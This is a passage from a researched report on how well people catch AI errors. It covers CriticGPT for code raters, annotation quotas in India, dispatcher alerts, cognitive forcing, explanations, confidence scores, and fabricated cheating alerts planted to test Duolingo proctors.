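Critiques also made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to find problems hard enough for this test, and the critic usually couldn't find the bugs in the failed attempts with a single critique. A critic may therefore be least useful on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where raters need the most help.

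McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether CriticGPT led to a better main model, because that would have meant running the whole training process with and without it. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. If every rater sees the same invented bug, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the reward model may learn to penalise correct code.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to bring such critics into its rating process. The work that needs checking has since grown. CriticGPT's examples were mostly short pieces of code, with mistakes that a comment could point to in one place. Coding agents now work for much longer without a person stepping in, and their mistakes may be spread across several files. A critic's comment is also an AI suggestion, and the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that raters who like AI may be too quick to accept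 it, especially if rejecting it takes extra work.

### Hourly targets

Experiments with paid volunteers don't show the working conditions of people who check AI outputs all day. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing work at two centres in India in the summer of 2022. Annotators there labelled data and corrected AI systems' mistakes for foreign and Indian clients. In one project, they watched video from shops without checkouts to check that the software had charged customers for the right items.

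Annotators recorded how many tasks they finished each hour, and one team leader told them they could go to lunch only if they had done 25. Where tasks arrived too irregularly for an hourly target, managers used average handle time, a measure common in call centres. A daily report showed each annotator's time in green if it met the figure agreed with the client and in red if it didn't. Each annotator's performance score combined these numbers with accuracy and a "goodwill" rating for things like flexibility and helping colleagues.

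The centres set targets by having annotators try a new kind of task for about an hour, but clients could push for more. In one mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, while the client expected 60 to 70. That would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. An hour-long trial also can't measure how tired people get after doing the same task for weeks.

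A higher hourly target can sharply reduce the number of errors that annotators have time to correct. Suppose it takes 45 seconds to check a suggestion properly and another minute to correct a wrong one, and a fifth of suggestions are wrong. At 60 suggestions an hour, the work takes 57 minutes. At 70, it takes over 66 minutes, so an annotator must either check less carefully or leave seven of the 14 errors uncorrected.

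Accuracy scores should discourage this, but they also gave annotators a reason to skip ambiguous items. Whenever a quality checker changed a verdict, the original annotator got an error on their record. One annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could her colleagues. One of them advised her to skip it, because low accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. If many annotators do this, the client gets clean data on easy cases and little on the ambiguous ones, from which its model might have learned the most.

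The counts also didn't reflect teamwork. When an adult and three children ran around a shop picking things up and putting them back, several annotators each followed one child through the video and then worked out the bill together. The task still counted as one person's output.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues didn't compare work with and without targets, so they can't say how many errors the targets caused. Both centres belonged to one company's network, and the annotators weren't comparing chatbots' answers, which can take much longer to judge. More time won't help people who lack the necessary knowledge. In the emissions experiment, participants spent about as long on suggestions they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly.

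Clients don't always want to pay for better checking. The client with the checkout-free shops had not asked for quality checkers, so the centre checked every task at its own expense and put its accuracy at 99.5%. It hoped to persuade the client to pay for this work, but a manager said the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time.

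## Remedies tested on reviewers

The annotation centre in India caught mistakes by having someone check every task again, which takes a lot of labour. Researchers have tested less labour-intensive ways to help reviewers catch an AI's errors. They have made people think before seeing the AI's answer, explained the answer, shown how confident the AI was, and slipped fake errors into people's ordinary work. Most of these remedies make reviewers accept fewer of the AI's answers, which helps only if they were accepting too many, and sometimes they accept too few.

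### When a reviewer adds accuracy

In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, how well people and AI did together depended heavily on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger. This table gives the differences in standard deviations, with a minus sign where the pair did worse.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI alone |
|---|---|
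| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

Reviewers in call centres, hospitals and insurers mostly choose from fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a flag. The figure for creating content is more encouraging but is based on only about a tenth of the results.

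On tasks where the AI was stronger than people, human-AI pairs still beat people working alone by 0.74, so comparing reviewers only with unaided colleagues is especially misleading there.

It isn't clear whether the shortfall is shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the shortfall was no smaller in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which used almost entirely different studies.

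The way people work with the AI may matter too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who could collaborate with an AI model scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than when working alone, and they gained even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. Most reviewers are in this second position, since they get a score or a flag and can't discuss it. (The paper calls the gain "synergy", but in Vaccaro and colleagues' terms it is augmentation.)

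### Correct alerts that dispatchers didn't act on

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, second by second, the likelihood of cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, they randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw it could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

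Over 16 months, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. Of the trial's confirmed arrests, all of which the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it (p = 0.15), and recognition took about 1.7 minutes either way.

With the alert on their screens, dispatchers still missed 22 of 318 cardiac arrests. This is under-reliance, but the trial was too small to show that the alerts were useless. Without alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of such arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of about 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial could have missed a benefit half as large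 as the maximum.

The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Fewer than 1% of calls involved a cardiac arrest, and about 82% of the alerts were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one.

Dispatchers might still have done better by obeying every alert. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that dispatchers in the two groups would then have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 extra ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. By the rule for deciding which breast scans to send to a radiologist, this looks worthwhile, because an unrecognised arrest is much worse than a wasted journey. However, recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and a wasted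 journey can delay help for someone else.

Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained dispatchers more. The service could also send the ambulance by default and let the dispatcher cancel it, which in Baum and Laux's terms would turn the dispatcher from a gate into a switch. The trial didn't test this. Acting by default would be a poor choice for accusations of fraud or child abuse, where a false alarm harms the person flagged.

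### Cognitive forcing

Requiring people to sign off on AI output doesn't ensure that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to try a system that drafts literature reviews and requires a person to approve each stage. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in the AI's summaries without further human checking. The survey followed about 15 minutes of use and didn't measure how carefully anyone checked, but it suggests that some people don't see having to approve something as a reason to check it.

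In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

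With cognitive forcing, participants had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer to see the AI's suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or worked without AI. The table shows how well each group identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
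| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the AI alone would have scored 75%.

The averages imply that forcing also made people reject good advice. When the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once must have got about 72% of the questions right, compared with about 67% under cognitive forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of questions and nothing else had changed, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by almost four points. These estimates are rough, but they show why a remedy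 that works in an experiment where the AI is often wrong could do harm with a better AI. It could still be worthwhile if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

The three versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign here that judging first works better than waiting. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound study either. A 30-second delay per case would add 100 minutes to the day of a reviewer with 200 cases.

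People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding mental work, but the evidence is mixed. Only those people got significantly better at finding the ideal replacement ingredient when the AI was wrong, but everyone, whether or not they enjoy such work, got much better at spotting which ingredient to remove.

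Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A hospital could, for instance, require a radiologist to judge first only when the software's confidence is low. This would save time and avoid needless doubt about good advice, but it wouldn't catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

### Explanations

If reviewers knew why an AI gave an answer, they might be able to spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested this on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They worked alone or with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Everyone with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words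 or sentences for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations, which is synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense, and 88% with an explanation for the AI's answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The citations that doctors saw beside a language model's advice had a similar effect.

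Participants had unusually good reasons to think for themselves. They could earn an extra bonus on the reviews only by being more accurate than the AI, and they found out after each answer whether it was right. This may be why the human-AI pairs did better than the AI alone, which such pairs usually don't.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the AI's two most likely answers. In one version, people saw both arguments only when the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Herdağdelen and colleagues proposed something similar after the farm trial. The beer and book experiments suggest that this approach can reduce deference without making answers more accurate. For the farm analysts, less deference might be enough, because the aim would be to make them notice the choice.

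Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that one reason explanations so often fail is that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task and the explanation against the benefit, and may sensibly decide to rely on the AI instead. They tested this by asking people to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI, while varying the effort required and the benefit, and found conditions in which explanations did reduce over-reliance.

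On this account, an explanation is useful if it makes an error easier to find. A person can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, but if they get a paragraph on why the AI prefers one exit, they still have to solve the maze themselves. Similarly, a supervisor can check a quotation from a call, but a confident paragraph about the agent's lack of empathy gives them nothing to check.

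The theory also predicts that people will check more if they are paid for accuracy. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference, but only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it. Many may have thought trying for it wasn't worth the effort.

Pooled results on explanations conflict. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when its output included explanations. That gain is relative to people working alone, so if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise the gain, even if they catch fewer errors.

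### Displayed confidence

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to look, as long as it is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about 70% of the time when its score is 70%. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were poorly calibrated and had to correct them before showing them to anyone.

In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews with the lowest corrected confidence scores. Someone who read only those 25, half the set, would have had the chance to correct all seven. However, a reviewer who relies on confidence scores has no reason to look for the eighth error, which was among the reviews on which the AI was more confident.

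It is less clear whether people use the scores well. Every participant who worked with Bansal and colleagues' AI saw its confidence, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of showing it. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis also found no significant benefit from displaying confidence.

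*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI's judgement when it confidently accused someone. Exam proctors, who see accusations all day, instead tended to wrongly accept them.

### Fabricated cheating alerts

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam whose results can affect university admissions and visas. Software checks each test taker's typing for signs of "copy-typing", or copying a text instead of composing one. If the software raises an alert, a proctor watches the recording and decides whether the person cheated.

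Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fabricated alerts to 170 exams in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong, and mixed them into the proctors' ordinary work without their knowledge. The test takers already had their results, which didn't change. The proctors rejected only 50% of the fabricated alerts. Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, adds that the proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy measures, which therefore had not revealed the problem.

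The proctors' guidelines may have contributed to the problem. They listed irregular typing as evidence of copy-typing, although the software had already flagged the irregular typing. A proctor could therefore "confirm" an alert by counting the same evidence twice, a mistake that radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also made.

In March 2025, the company removed irregular typing from the list and added the presence of an outside resource. It also told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. That July, proctors rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts attached to another 170 exams.

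This is a large improvement for a change of wording, but something else may have contributed, because the company introduced the new rule for everyone at once and the two tests used different exams five months apart. The proctors still accepted 29% of the fabricated alerts. The new guidelines continued to count unusual eye and body movements as evidence, though many honest people look away from the screen to think.

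### How many real accusations were false?

The 50% figure is the share of fabricated alerts that proctors accepted, not the share of their real accusations that were false. The software wrongly flags only about 1% of people who aren't copy-typing, so it would flag about 100 out of 10,000 honest test takers. If proctors treated these alerts like the fabricated ones, they would uphold 50 of them under the old guidelines and 29 under the new ones.

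The share of real alerts that proctors rejected gives a rough upper limit on how many of their accusations were false. Under the old guidelines, they rejected 9% of real alerts. If they rejected half of the false ones, as they did with the fabricated alerts, at most 18 of every 100 real alerts were false. That leaves at most 9 false alerts among the 91 they upheld, or about 10% of their accusations. The same calculation gives about 6% for the new guidelines. However, real false alerts may be harder to reject than fabricated ones, because the person's typing really did look odd.

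After the change, proctors also rejected 13% of real alerts, up from 9%. Belzak and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which proctors who are more cautious about false alerts also dismiss some real cheating. They may be right, but they didn't know which real alerts were correct. If 18% were false, better detection of false alerts would explain almost the whole increase, and proctors might have missed no more cheating than before. If only 5% were false, it would explain about one of the four percentage points.

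The fabricated alerts also revealed that proctors treated test takers from different countries differently. Under the old guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the alerts about test takers from the United States, Canada and France, but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers and 40% of those about Indian ones. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87% of the alerts about the Western group, 71% of those about the Chinese group and 58% of those about the Indian group. Each group had between 15 and 30 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between Western and Chinese test takers under the old guidelines is too large to put down to chance. The company could hardly have found this problem from real alerts, because the groups might have been cheating at different rates.

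### Planting errors in other workplaces

Other organisations could run this test fairly cheaply. With about 170 planted errors, the rejection rate would have a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, enough to tell a careful team from one that accepts everything. Avoiding harm would be harder. Duolingo could use finished exams, but a child-protection hotline would have to make sure nobody investigated a family because of a made-up score.

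Planted errors might also train reviewers if someone told them afterwards which ones they had missed. Belzak and colleagues did not tell the proctors, so their study can't show whether that works. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may also look harder for a while, which is good for vigilance but makes the measurement less typical of ordinary work.

Ortmann Lee recommends asking reviewers separately whether the detection was correct and whether the person broke a rule, because a single button can combine the two questions. Suppose software reports that a test taker is wearing headphones, and the proctor sees a hearing aid. The proctor will decline to penalise the person, and the system may record this as a detector mistake, even though the detector correctly found something that looks like headphones. If the company trains the detector on these records, it will be using a correct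 detection labelled as an error.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The proctors' study doesn't show whether people would have trusted a human colleague's false alert just as much. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

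When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.58 for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average gap in the colleague group. When the mark was too generous, the stated source made no significant difference.

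The label's effect was small compared with the teachers' general reluctance to correct the mark fully. The original mark was three points off, and the list made the right one easy to work out. Yet teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still ended up 1.4 points off when it was too harsh and 1.9 when it was too generous. Hiding that a mark came from an AI would therefore leave most of the problem. Having teachers mark the work before they see anyone else's mark might work better, although the experiment didn't test this.

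Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. But teachers in their study rated human graders as more able in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so the answers may partly be justifications for that choice.

The extra deference appeared among teachers who were younger than 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not clearly among the others. The differences between groups are uncertain, but the result gives schools little reason to assume that their keenest users of AI will be their best reviewers.

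Pupils at least have a reason to challenge harsh marks, so a school that lets them see how their work was marked and ask for another look could correct some of the errors that teachers leave in place.

### Combining separate judgements

All of these remedies leave one person to judge how much weight the AI's answer deserves, which people often do badly. An organisation can instead collect judgements from people and AI systems separately and combine them by a fixed rule. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* did this with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors.

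If two doctors and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Showing the doctors the AI's answer before they vote would make their errors more alike and reduce this benefit. But voting means paying several people to judge each case, and it leaves no one person accountable for the result.

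Another option is to give the person and the AI different parts of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this by a fixed plan, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. They call this analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split. The child-welfare teams in Colorado may have worked somewhat like this, by relying on the score to cover much of the family's past.
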